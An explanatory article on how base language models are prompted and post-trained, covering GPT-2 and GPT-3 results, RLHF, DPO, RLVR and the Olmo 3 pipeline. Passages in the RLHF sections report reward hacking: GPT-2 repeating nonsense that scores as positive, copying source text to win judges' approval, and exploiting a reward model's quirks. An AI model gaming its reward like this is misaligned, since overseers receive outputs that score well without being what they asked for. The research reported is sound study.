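| Grew up in Mykonos, speaks fluent | Creole | Greek |
| Grew up in Trenton, speaks fluent | Spanish | Spanish |
| Grew up in Hamburg, speaks fluent | English | German |

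Alexander counted between five and seven of the new answers as right and defended some of the others. An American who mentions speaking a language fluently is probably not talking about English, so "Spanish" is a fair guess for Trenton, a city in New Jersey. When he changed the prompt to "If someone grew up in Trenton, their first language is most likely", the model wrote "English". It also placed the lost keys correctly when he wrote the problem as a question and answer. So those two failures came at least partly from prompts that didn't state the task. The cookie answer is harder to excuse, because no ordinary kind of document would describe 24 cookies on four plates with one on each.

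In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), Marcus agreed that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer correctly, but saw "zero qualitative change". He also passed on a good objection from his collaborator Ernest Davis, that Alexander had retested only prompts the older models got wrong, so he couldn't have noticed any that newer models had started getting wrong. Even a model that answers at random will seem to improve under this procedure. If it gets half of 100 questions right and is asked the 50 failed ones again, it will get about 25 right without having changed.

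This objection matters less for the nine GPT-2 prompts. If GPT-2 had about a 20.6% chance of answering each one correctly, as on Marcus's benchmark, a second attempt would have produced about two right answers on average, and five or more only about 2% of the time. The objection is more serious for the six prompts Alexander used to compare two versions of GPT-3, where he scored the newer one at 4.5 out of 6. Davis reran all the questions that he and Marcus had put to the original GPT-3 and found a much smaller improvement, with some answers now worse.

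Marcus then offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures in GPT-4 within a day. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* (2025), a LessWrong post, reports that GPT-4 correctly answered most of the 15 problems that Marcus had listed against GPT-3. It also describes his newer complaint that ChatGPT had left several states out of a table of the United States. According to the post, o1 made none of the mistakes that Marcus had reported when it was given the same requests. This OpenAI model had extra reinforcement learning and could check its work before answering.

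In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), Marcus replied that prompts discussed in public can end up in training data, so success on them proves little. This time the dispute was about pictures, and within minutes he had found new requests that ChatGPT's image generator got wrong. He predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

The evidence contradicts Marcus on the point that mattered most in 2020. He had presented errors such as miscounting trophies and matching languages to the wrong places as signs that text prediction was the wrong foundation, but models built on it stopped making those errors within about two years. His later position, that someone can always find a new failure, is much easier to defend but less informative about what the models can do. Alexander's forecast is better supported than his explanation. The full title of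 his essay credits the improvement to size, but GPT-3 had more training text than GPT-2 as well as more than 100 times the parameters. OpenAI had also begun to train its newer GPT-3 models to follow instructions, and o1 had further training of a different kind.

### Size, training text and training length

The four GPT-2 models show the effect of size more clearly because OpenAI trained them all on WebText. Their LAMBADA results with the stop-word filter were as follows.

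| Parameters, as first published | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 35.13 | 45.99% |
| 345 million | 15.60 | 55.48% |
| 762 million | 10.87 | 60.12% |
| 1,542 million | 8.63 | 63.24% |

Larger models were clearly more accurate, but each doubling in size added less accuracy, roughly 6 points at first, then 4, then 3. On Natural Questions, the largest model answered 5.3 times as many questions correctly as the smallest. Even the largest model predicted its training text only about as well as text it had never seen. GPT-2 therefore hadn't learned all it could from WebText, and longer training would probably have improved it at the same size.

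Training on more text was not enough to make models of GPT-2's size good at arithmetic. For their 2020 GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes on 300 billion tokens each, while GPT-2's training set, the 40 GB WebText, contained roughly 10 billion. The models of about GPT-2's size still did poorly on every arithmetic test. Even a model with 13 billion parameters could add or subtract two-digit numbers only about half the time, while the full GPT-3 nearly always could. In 2020, it looked as if a model had to be very large to do arithmetic.

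Small models have since overturned that impression. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B-Base, released in 2025, is only slightly larger than GPT-2. Given solved examples in the prompt, it correctly answers about three quarters of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. Its size can't explain the difference from GPT-2. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, thousands of times the size of WebText, and deliberately included a lot of mathematics, some of it written by other models. The comparison can't separate the effect of the amount of text from the effect of the kind of text, though the GPT-3 results suggest that more ordinary web pages alone would not have been enough.

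## How were completion models made to do tasks by prompting alone?

A user who can't change a model's parameters can still change which text is likely to come next by writing the beginning of a document in which the wanted answer would naturally follow. Radford and colleagues did this on a small scale when they put "TL;DR:" after news articles. In 2020, OpenAI tested GPT-3 this way on dozens of tasks, and in 2021 the AI company Anthropic used one long prompt to turn a base model into a rough general assistant.

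### One request, four prompts

When prompted with only a close variant of "List three causes of the First World War," the Ministral base model wrote a homework-help page that named no causes.

A better prompt opens a document whose writer is already answering: "The First World War had three main causes. The first was". The next words almost have to name a cause. But the model may continue into a whole essay after the third cause, and the prompt doesn't establish what kind of document it is. A textbook and an angry forum post could both begin this way, and the textbook is more reliable. Brown and colleagues ran into this problem when they gave GPT-3 the first sentence of a news story. The model often treated it as a tweet and added invented replies. They solved this by putting three complete news articles before the new headline. Readers then asked to tell GPT-3's short articles from real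 ones were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A few-shot prompt shows the task with solved examples:

```
Event: French Revolution. Three causes: royal debt, bread shortages, unequal taxes.
Event: American Revolution. Three causes: new taxes, no seats in Parliament, limits on settlement.
Event: First World War. Three causes:
```

The examples set the length and format of the answer, but they may also suggest things the user didn't intend. Both events here are revolutions with taxes among their causes, and a weak model might list taxes as a cause for 1914 too. After the answer, the model will most likely write another "Event:" line, so the user sets a stop sequence. When this string appears in the output, the program ends the completion and removes the string. A line break would work here.

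The fourth option is a dialogue script. The prompt introduces a conversation between a person and a knowledgeable assistant, puts the request on a line labelled "Human:" and ends with the label "Assistant:". This works for almost any request, whereas the few-shot prompt above only works for causes of events. Because the script has two speakers, the model will usually write the person's next line after the answer. Making "Human:" the stop sequence prevents this unless the model uses a different label, such as "User:". It also cuts short any answer that happens to contain "Human:".

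Small cues still matter for recent base models. QSTN's *Guide*, the manual for a tool that runs surveys on language models, gives Qwen3-0.6B-Base a question about what it would most enjoy doing on a quiet afternoon, with four lettered options. With no answer cue, the model continued with a remark about each option being "answered by a percentage". When the prompt ended in "Answer: (" and the stop sequence was a closing bracket, the model wrote "A". The cue fixed the form of the answer, but the result is little evidence that the model prefers option A, reading a book, because A is also the first letter on the list.

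### What examples added to GPT-3

Brown and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt without changing GPT-3's parameters. A zero-shot prompt only described the task, a one-shot prompt added a solved example, and a few-shot prompt usually added between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit in the context of 2,048 tokens. The table gives results for the full model with 175 billion parameters. Translation scores are in BLEU, and all other scores are the percentage correct.

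| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions, no passage) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| French to English | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 |
| Removing stray symbols from a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 answered about seven times as many Natural Questions correctly as GPT-2 had. On LAMBADA, GPT-2 had lost points because its prompts didn't indicate that only one word was missing. The few-shot prompts for GPT-3 indicated this by ending each example passage with a blank, followed by the missing word. A single example in this format made GPT-3 less accurate, perhaps because the model needs several to recognize the pattern. The format also lowered the accuracy of the smallest GPT-3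 model by almost 20%. On most tasks, larger models gained more from examples than smaller ones did.

Examples can help without teaching the model anything, by giving it better evidence about what kind of document it is continuing. The imaginary model described earlier was right 90% of the time in a quiz, 5% in a personal story and 22% overall, because its prompt made a quiz only 20% likely, which is odds of 1 to 4. If a solved example is ten times as likely to appear in a quiz as in a story, one example raises the odds of a quiz to 10 to 4, or 71%, and the chance of a right answer to 0.71 × 0.9 + 0.29 × 0.05 ≈ 66%. A second example raises the odds to 100 to 4 and the chance of a right answer to about 87%.

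Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that examples often work by locating a task the model has already learned. Their evidence was that zero-shot prompts could do significantly better than few-shot prompts on GPT-3. This explanation fits translation, since nobody can learn French from a page of sentences. It fits the stray-symbol task less well. Web pages rarely contain words like "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and GPT-3 could barely do the task from a description, yet it succeeded two thirds of the time after many examples. Brown and colleagues thought GPT-3 might be learning such artificial tasks from the prompt itself, but left open how far this was true of other tasks.

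Examples did not help with every task. GPT-3 scored 49.4% on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, where guessing gives 50%, and rewording the prompt didn't help. It was also weak at judging whether one sentence follows from another. On RACE, a set of English exams, it got 46.8% of the high-school questions right, while the best specially trained system got 90%. Brown and colleagues suspected that reading from left to right was part of the problem. GPT-3 processes the first sentence before it has any information about the second, and it can't go back. It probably failed on the backwards words because a token usually covers several letters and the model never receives them separately.

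### A prompt of fourteen conversations

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) extended the dialogue script into a general assistant. Two of the Anthropic researchers wrote fourteen fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in total, in which the assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. They put these before each new request and used "Human:" as the stop sequence. The base models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

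The researchers wrote about 200 test items, each with a better and a worse reply, and checked whether each model gave the better reply a higher probability. The prompt raised accuracy, and larger models benefited more. Scores also rose on items about avoiding harm, although none of the fourteen conversations in the prompt showed the assistant refusing anything.

Paid contractors then chatted with pairs of models and chose the better reply, in about 6,000 comparisons. They preferred the prompted 52-billion-parameter model to the prompted 200-million-parameter one 84% of the time. The test left out models without a prompt because they would rarely have kept to the dialogue format, so it didn't measure how much the prompt improved the replies overall. Most of the prompt's length made little difference at 52 billion parameters, where the full prompt beat a prompt with a single sample conversation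 only 53% of the time.

Two other results are harder to attribute to the fourteen conversations in the prompt. The prompt reduced the toxicity of completions, as scored by a program, and it helped the two largest models solve more Python problems while making smaller ones worse. In the toxicity test, however, the scripted request also asked for something "non-toxic", and the unprompted models never received that request. In the Python test, the scripted reply began with the assistant saying it had tested the function and knew it was correct. Good code is more likely than bad code to follow that sentence, so the conversations may not account for all of the improvement.

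The prompt also took up about four fifths of the 8,192-token context, so Askell and colleagues developed context distillation, which trains the effect of a prompt into the model's parameters. Ordinary training on the fourteen conversations would not have had the same effect. For example, if a prompt counts from 1 to 63, the model predicts 64 next. A model trained on that sequence becomes very good at counting but doesn't start new texts at 64, because training teaches it that such sequences are common without putting one in its context.

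Context distillation instead trains a model without the prompt to make the same predictions as a model with it. The loss is

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) ),

where C is the prompt, X is other text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are. For each token it equals Σ p₀ log(p₀/p_θ), summed over the possible tokens. Suppose the prompted model gives 0.8 to a token that starts an answer and 0.2 to one that starts another question, while the unprompted model has these the other way round. The loss is 0.8 × ln 4 − 0.2 × ln 4 ≈ 0.83. If training moves the second model to 0.7 and 0.3, the loss falls to about 0.03, and it reaches zero when the two match.

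The researchers put the fourteen conversations in front of many texts, half ordinary pre-training data and half questions and answers from Stack Exchange. They ran the 52-billion-parameter model on each text and stored its 50 most probable tokens at every position. They then trained models of all sizes to reproduce those probabilities without the conversations. The distilled models did about as well as prompted ones on toxicity, and contractors preferred them in 46% of comparisons with prompted models of the same size. Distillation therefore kept most of the effect and freed the space the conversations had occupied in the context. Some of the smaller models' benefit may have come from copying a larger model.

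### Wording and order

*Calibrate Before Use* (2021) reports an extreme case of example order affecting accuracy. A version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters had to label film reviews as positive or negative, given a prompt with one example of each. Its accuracy was 88.5% with the negative example first and 51.3%, close to guessing, with the positive one first. This happened partly because a prompt can make one label likely regardless of the review. The researchers measured this bias by putting "N/A" in place of a review, then adjusted the probabilities to cancel it. In another test on film reviews, the adjustment raised accuracy from 66.5% to 74.2%.

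Order typically has a much smaller effect in newer models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested models with up to 27 billion parameters, along with GPT-5-nano, a small chat model from OpenAI. Shuffling the same examples produced a standard deviation in accuracy of about 2.0 percentage points, almost as much as replacing them with different examples (2.3). No order was universally good. The best order for one set of mathematics problems did no better than a random order on another.

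Base models are still more sensitive to format than their assistant-trained versions. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 50 open models on prompts that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. They measured how much the influence of each combination of words on the answer changed, from 0 for no change to 2 if every influence vanished or reversed. Scores ranged from 1.27 for a large instruct model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to 1.75 for the base model Mistral-7B-v0.3. Almost every instruct model scored lower than its base model. Adding examples also lowered the scores, and for most models the first example made the most difference, as in the quiz calculation above.

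Assistant training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character separating the examples in prompts for instruct models. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, changed by 18 to 29 points, and a 70-billion-parameter model was no steadier than an 8-billion-parameter one. Qin and colleagues found larger models steadier, but they varied other details and measured influences inside the model instead of accuracy. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that instruct models classified single sentences much less accurately when the instruction was separated from the sentence. One possible reason is that the sentence then looks like text to continue.

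No single format suits all base models either. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Llama and DeepSeek base models answered more questions with a template, while Qwen2.5 models did best with the question alone. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) also found that template choice significantly changed Qwen2.5-32B-Base's mathematics scores.

### Space, extra turns and borrowed quality

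Examples in the prompt leave less room for the conversation. *In-Context Alignment* (2023) got the base version of Llama 2 to chat by showing it example requests with answers, chosen from a collection of 9,716 for their similarity to the user's request. These examples took up to 3,000 tokens, leaving 1,000 for the reply. Longer contexts have since made this less of a constraint, and URIAL, another method from 2023, needed only three examples. Long prompts can still be worthwhile, because earlier work cited by Su and colleagues found that models given hundreds of examples become much less sensitive to the order of the examples.

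Invented user turns can distort measurements as well as annoy users. In the toxicity test, models that continued past their own answer typically wrote a reply from the user, such as "Thanks! This looks great!" These friendly replies lowered the measured toxicity by more than the fourteen conversations did, so Askell and colleagues blocked the "Human:" label. A stop sequence is still the usual remedy with base models, though QSTN warns that even a well-chosen cue doesn't guarantee a valid answer.

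The last limit is harder to fix with a better prompt. A base model predicts what the writer or character in the text would say, which may be worse than the best answer the model could give. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this with the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given the opening of a story in which Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself, the model wrote a continuation in which he gives her a lukewarm reference. That is believable in the story, but a user asking for a reference would want a good one. A script with a helpful assistant makes helpful replies more likely, but the paper describes a base model prompted this way as still a text predictor.

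Askell and colleagues worried that such a model might only imitate the kinds of assistant in its training text, and so never outperform them. It might also copy claims that are true of a human assistant but false of the model, such as that it can book a flight.

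## How is a completion model trained into an assistant?

A prompt affects a model's output only while the prompt is in the context. Post-training changes the model's parameters, so a request alone is enough to get an answer. Most developers start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers. They then train on judgements of which of two answers is better, and often finish with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Each stage starts from the parameters the previous one produced.

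### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT continues next-token training on a new kind of document: conversations laid out in the chat template, with a good answer in each assistant turn. The loss is the same as in pre-training, but it normally counts only the assistant's tokens:

L = −Σ log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁), summed over the positions t of the assistant's tokens.

The user's tokens remain in the context and influence every prediction, but the model isn't trained to write them.

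Suppose the user asks for the capital of France and the example answer is "Paris" followed by the end marker. A base model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.8 but the end marker only 0.1, because more text usually follows in web pages. The loss is −ln 0.8 − ln 0.1 ≈ 0.223 + 2.303 = 2.526. The model already gives "Paris" a high probability, so nearly all of the loss comes from the end marker, and training on this example will mostly make the model more likely to stop after the answer.

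A sample program in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on post-training, trains a base model with about 1 billion parameters on No Robots, a set of roughly 10,000 examples written by people. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and writes malformed turn markers. After a few hundred updates, it answers the same prompts concisely and stops. The updates are small so that they don't erase what the model learned in pre-training. In OLMo 2, a family of open models, the peak learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 30 times lower in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) than in pre-training.

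The first large collections of instructions came from existing research datasets. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote more than 60 datasets as instructions. For example, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled for whether one follows from the other can become a set of written questions with "yes" or "no" answers. The team trained a 137-billion-parameter base model on these instructions, called it FLAN, and tested it on types of task left out of its training. FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) introduced T0, a model trained in a similar way with many wordings for each task. T0 often outperformed models many times its size.

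These models were good at following instructions that resembled research tests, but most users wanted something else. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) looked at what customers asked for through OpenAI's API, its paid service for developers. About 57% of the requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were for classification or question answering. The researchers trained one version of GPT-3 on about a million examples from the FLAN collection and another on about a million from T0's. Both did slightly worse on customers' requests than a version trained on about 13,000 examples that OpenAI had collected for the purpose, so the kind of example mattered more than the number for this use.

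### Turning preferences into a score

SFT needs someone to write a good answer to every request, and it never shows the model a bad one. Comparing two answers is usually easier than writing one, so preference training collects comparisons and, in its original form, uses them to train a second model, the reward model.

A reward model is usually a copy of the language model whose last step produces a single number instead of a next-token distribution. Given a request x and an answer y, it computes a score r(x, y). The standard theory, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first answer:

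P(first preferred) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If y_w is the answer the rater chose and y_l the one the rater rejected, the loss is

L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

Suppose a rater compares two answers to the request "List three causes of World War I." Answer A names three causes and explains each in a sentence, while answer B only names them. The rater prefers A, but the untrained reward model scores A at 0.2 and B at 1.2. The model therefore gives the rater's choice a probability of σ(−1) ≈ 0.27, and the loss is −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31. Training raises A's score and lowers B's. Once A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the probability is σ(1) ≈ 0.73 and the loss is 0.31.

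A wider gap would reduce the loss on this comparison further. But if 27% of raters prefer B, a wider gap also raises the loss on their comparisons, and the average loss is lowest at a gap of 1. Only the difference between the scores matters, because adding the same amount to both leaves the loss unchanged.

### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

The next step in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The language model writes answers to many requests, and the reward model scores them. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in answers that scored better than expected and lowers it for the rest. The early systems used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model.

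If p₀ is the model at the start of this stage and p is the model in training, the aim is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β D_KL(p ‖ p₀).

The first term is the average score of p's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from p₀, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Askell and colleagues used for context distillation. The program subtracts β log(p(y|x) / p₀(y|x)) from the score of each answer, so an answer loses points if it is much more likely under p than under p₀.

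For a given reward model, the best possible result has a simple form:

p*(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β).

Suppose A and B are the only possible answers to the request about the war, and the starting model gives A a probability of 0.2 and B 0.8. A scores 1 point higher than B. With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the odds of A by e² ≈ 7.4, from 0.25 to about 1.85, so A's probability rises to 65%. With β = 1 it rises only to 40%, and with β = 0.1 it reaches 99.98%. With no penalty, the model scores highest by writing A every time, even though more than a quarter of raters prefer B. A weak penalty can therefore also make a model's answers much less varied.

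In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue passages from novels in a positive tone, as scored by a program trained to recognize positive product reviews. Without the penalty, the model continued very different passages with the same string: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The scoring program rated such text 99.97% likely to be positive. It had learned only from real reviews, so its scores meant little for text unlike anything people write. The penalty keeps the model's output close to ordinary text, where the scores are more reliable.

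It doesn't solve the problem completely. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They used one to train the language model and the other only to check the results. After about 150,000 training samples, higher scores from the first reward model no longer led to higher scores from the second. By then the language model was learning the quirks of the first reward model instead of what raters liked.

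### GPT-2 trained on human judgements

In their main experiments, Ziegler and colleagues used the second-largest GPT-2 and hired people to choose the best of four outputs. About 5,000 such choices were enough to change the model's style. Judges preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time when the goal was a positive tone and 86% of the time when it was vivid description.

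Summarizing was harder. With 60,000 judgements, the model learned to copy, taking 98% of the sentences in its news summaries and 71% of those in its Reddit summaries whole from the source text. It copied selectively, starting its summary with the article's first three words for 78% of all news articles but only 1.4% of those that opened with a label such as "Winner:".

The researchers offered two explanations for the copying. First, copying is an easy way to be accurate. When they checked 30 news summaries themselves, 29 were accurate, compared with 6 from GPT-2 without the training. Second, the instructions told judges to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and a judge in a hurry can check a copied sentence quickly. Judges preferred the copied summaries to those written by people 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit. Training had therefore produced the kind of summary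 the judges chose, which was not quite what the researchers wanted. The same judges preferred the article's first three sentences to the model's summary 60% of the time.

In a more alarming case, someone reorganizing the code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so that training favoured the text people had rated worst. That would normally produce gibberish, but the same error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the model kept writing natural language. Judges had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested giving judges a way to stop a training run.

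### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues applied the whole sequence to GPT-3 and named the resulting models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the models' outputs. The prompts came from the contractors and from customers who had tried earlier versions.

| Training stage | Prompts from contractors | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
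| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

Contractors had to write most of the early requests because people rarely gave GPT-3 plain instructions. To train the reward model, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Nine ranked answers give 36 pairs to compare, so the 33,000 prompts produced many times more comparisons than there were prompts. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model began to memorize them, so they processed all the pairs from each prompt together instead.

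Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Part of that advantage came from GPT-3 not being told what to do, so the researchers also gave it a few-shot prompt, the best that two of them could find in an hour each. Contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the models hadn't just learned the tastes of the people who produced it.

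InstructGPT could follow kinds of instructions that were rare in its training data, such as those in languages other than English, which made up less than 4% of the examples. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story requests, while InstructGPT wrote the story. However, InstructGPT sometimes replied in English to requests in other languages.

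The results on accuracy and harm were more mixed:

- **Truthfulness.** On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The smallest InstructGPT was an exception and did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. On tasks such as summarizing, where everything in the answer should come from the supplied text, the rate of invented information fell from 41% to 21%.
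- **Toxicity.** When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the difference disappeared. When asked to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3, because it was better at following instructions. Tests of social bias showed no improvement.
- **Older benchmarks.** Reinforcement learning lowered scores on reading comprehension, on a test of choosing sensible sentence endings and on translation from French to English.

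To limit the drops in benchmark scores, the researchers added a third term to the objective, γ E[log p(x)], where x is ordinary pre-training text. This term rewards the model for continuing to predict such text well. It reduced the drops on every benchmark and eliminated the drop on sentence endings, but the model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. A stronger KL penalty worked less well.

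Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the largest model took less than 2% of the compute needed to pre-train GPT-3. For these customers, this small amount of post-training helped more than a hundredfold increase in model size.

### Preference training without a reward model

RLHF is complicated to run, because it needs a separate reward model and has to generate new answers throughout training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that avoids both. It starts from the formula for the best possible model, p*. Solving that formula for the reward gives

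r(x, y) = β log(p*(y|x) / p₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for request x add up to 1. It is the same for every answer to a request, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Substituting the difference into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself:

L = −log σ(β log[p(y_w|x)/p₀(y_w|x)] − β log[p(y_l|x)/p₀(y_l|x)]).

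For the two answers about the First World War, DPO gives the same result as training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning. At the start, p equals p₀, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is −ln σ(0) = 0.69. When A's probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.65 and B's has fallen from 0.8 to 0.35, the expression inside σ is 0.5 × (1.18 + 0.82) = 1.00 and the loss is 0.31. The reward model reached the same gap and loss, and reinforcement learning with β = 0.5 would have produced the same 65% probability for A. DPO reaches this result in one stage of ordinary training on stored pairs.

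The example has only two answers, but a real model can give countless others. DPO's loss depends only on how the probability of the chosen answer changes relative to that of the rejected one, so it can fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected answer drops faster. Some developers therefore add a term that directly rewards a high probability for the chosen answer. DPO also learns only from previously collected answers, so it can't correct new mistakes that appear as the model changes.

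*Direct Preference Optimization* reported results similar to or better than those of existing RLHF methods. According to Lambert, well-known models trained with DPO appeared only months later, once developers found that it needed unusually small updates. DPO then became common in open models, including Meta's Llama 3, because it is much easier to run.

### Rewards from checkable answers

For some requests, a program can check the answer without human judgment, for example by comparing a number with the known solution to a mathematics problem or by running code against tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such a check in place of the reward model. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails.

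A popular algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with one another. The adjustment for attempt i is proportional to

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r).

If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an adjustment of +1.73, and each wrong attempt gets −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely, including any reasoning before the answer. If all eight attempts are correct or all eight are wrong, every adjustment is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

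A correct answer is harder to fake than a high score from a reward model, and many recent RLVR runs drop the KL penalty to let the model change more. Developers often add small rewards for other behavior, such as placing the reasoning between the right markers or staying in one language.

Lambert also describes evidence that reinforcement learning can produce more general skills than SFT. In a 2025 experiment, Chu and colleagues trained models to follow a route through city streets using directions such as "north", then tested them with "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of each step on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT lowered it to 1.3%. The models were trained on a single task, and SFT on a broad mixture of conversations is unlikely to do so much damage. Researchers still disagree about whether RLVR adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

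RLVR has also increased post-training's share of the total computing used in training. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that made the method famous, reinforcement learning took about 5% as much computing as pre-training. Lambert expects the share to keep growing.

### A complete pipeline: Olmo 3

Large companies rarely publish full details of their post-training, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released the data, code and intermediate models for every training stage of its Olmo 3 family. The table shows what went into Olmo 3 Instruct, the version for general chat. The post-training figures come from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), which used the Olmo models to compare the stages.

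| Stage | Training data |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens, chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering |
| Long-document training | 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size |
| SFT | About 2.2 million examples |
| DPO | About 260,000 pairs of answers |
| RLVR | About 105,000 prompts |

The institute first trained a sister model, Olmo 3 Think, on examples with a long stretch of reasoning before the answer. SFT for Instruct started from the resulting model rather than directly from the base model, and used answers without the reasoning, including examples of how to call outside software. Other language models, such as GPT-4.1, produced much of the SFT data, and a GPT model judged some of the preference pairs, whereas people had done this work for InstructGPT.

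The stages also differ from the simple scheme. The institute included instructions and worked reasoning in mid-training, before post-training began. Its final stage covers mathematics, code and general chat, though no program can check chat answers. A third branch, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, so researchers can study that stage alone.

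Training the 32-billion-parameter Think model took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. *Olmo 3* puts the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per chip per hour. Pre-training and the two stages after it took about 47 days. Post-training took about nine, partly because the team ran each post-training stage several times with different settings. The institute later continued the reinforcement learning for about four weeks on roughly 200 chips to make Olmo 3.1 Think. That model scored 78.1% on the 2025 AIME, a difficult school mathematics contest, compared with 0.9% for the previous generation's Olmo 2 Instruct. On PopQA, which tests recall of facts, it scored 30.9%, compared with 37.2% for Olmo 2 Instruct. The two generations have different base models, so post-training alone can't explain either difference.

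In some newer pipelines, developers train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding after a shared SFT stage. They then train a single model to match the specialists' next-token probabilities on text that the single model has generated. Lambert reports that Moonshot combined nine specialists this way for Kimi K3, and DeepSeek combined more than ten for V4.

### The whole process for under $100

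nanochat, a project by Andrej Karpathy, takes a small model through the same kinds of stage. The standard model from its first release in October 2025 had about 561 million parameters. The whole run took 3 hours and 51 minutes and cost about $100. The base model scored 0.222 on CORE, the combined score from 22 tests on which GPT-2 gets 0.257, so it was somewhat weaker than GPT-2.

Willison lists the data for the later stages. Mid-training used 568,000 examples, mostly conversations, with some multiple-choice questions and 8,000 school mathematics problems. SFT used another 21,400. The final stage, reinforcement learning, used only the mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after each stage.

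| Test | Mid-training | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 35.6 | 38.8 | – |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 28.8 | 28.1 | – |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 31.1 | 31.5 | – |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2.5 | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 6.7 | 8.5 | – |

The first three tests are multiple choice, and guessing would give about 25%. SFT barely changed the scores on two of them. The coding gain is three more solved problems out of 164, which could easily be luck. Mathematics improved most clearly, with correct answers roughly tripling from 33 to 100 out of 1,319, but the finished model still got more than 90% wrong. After the full training sequence, a model of this size responds like an assistant but is not very competent.

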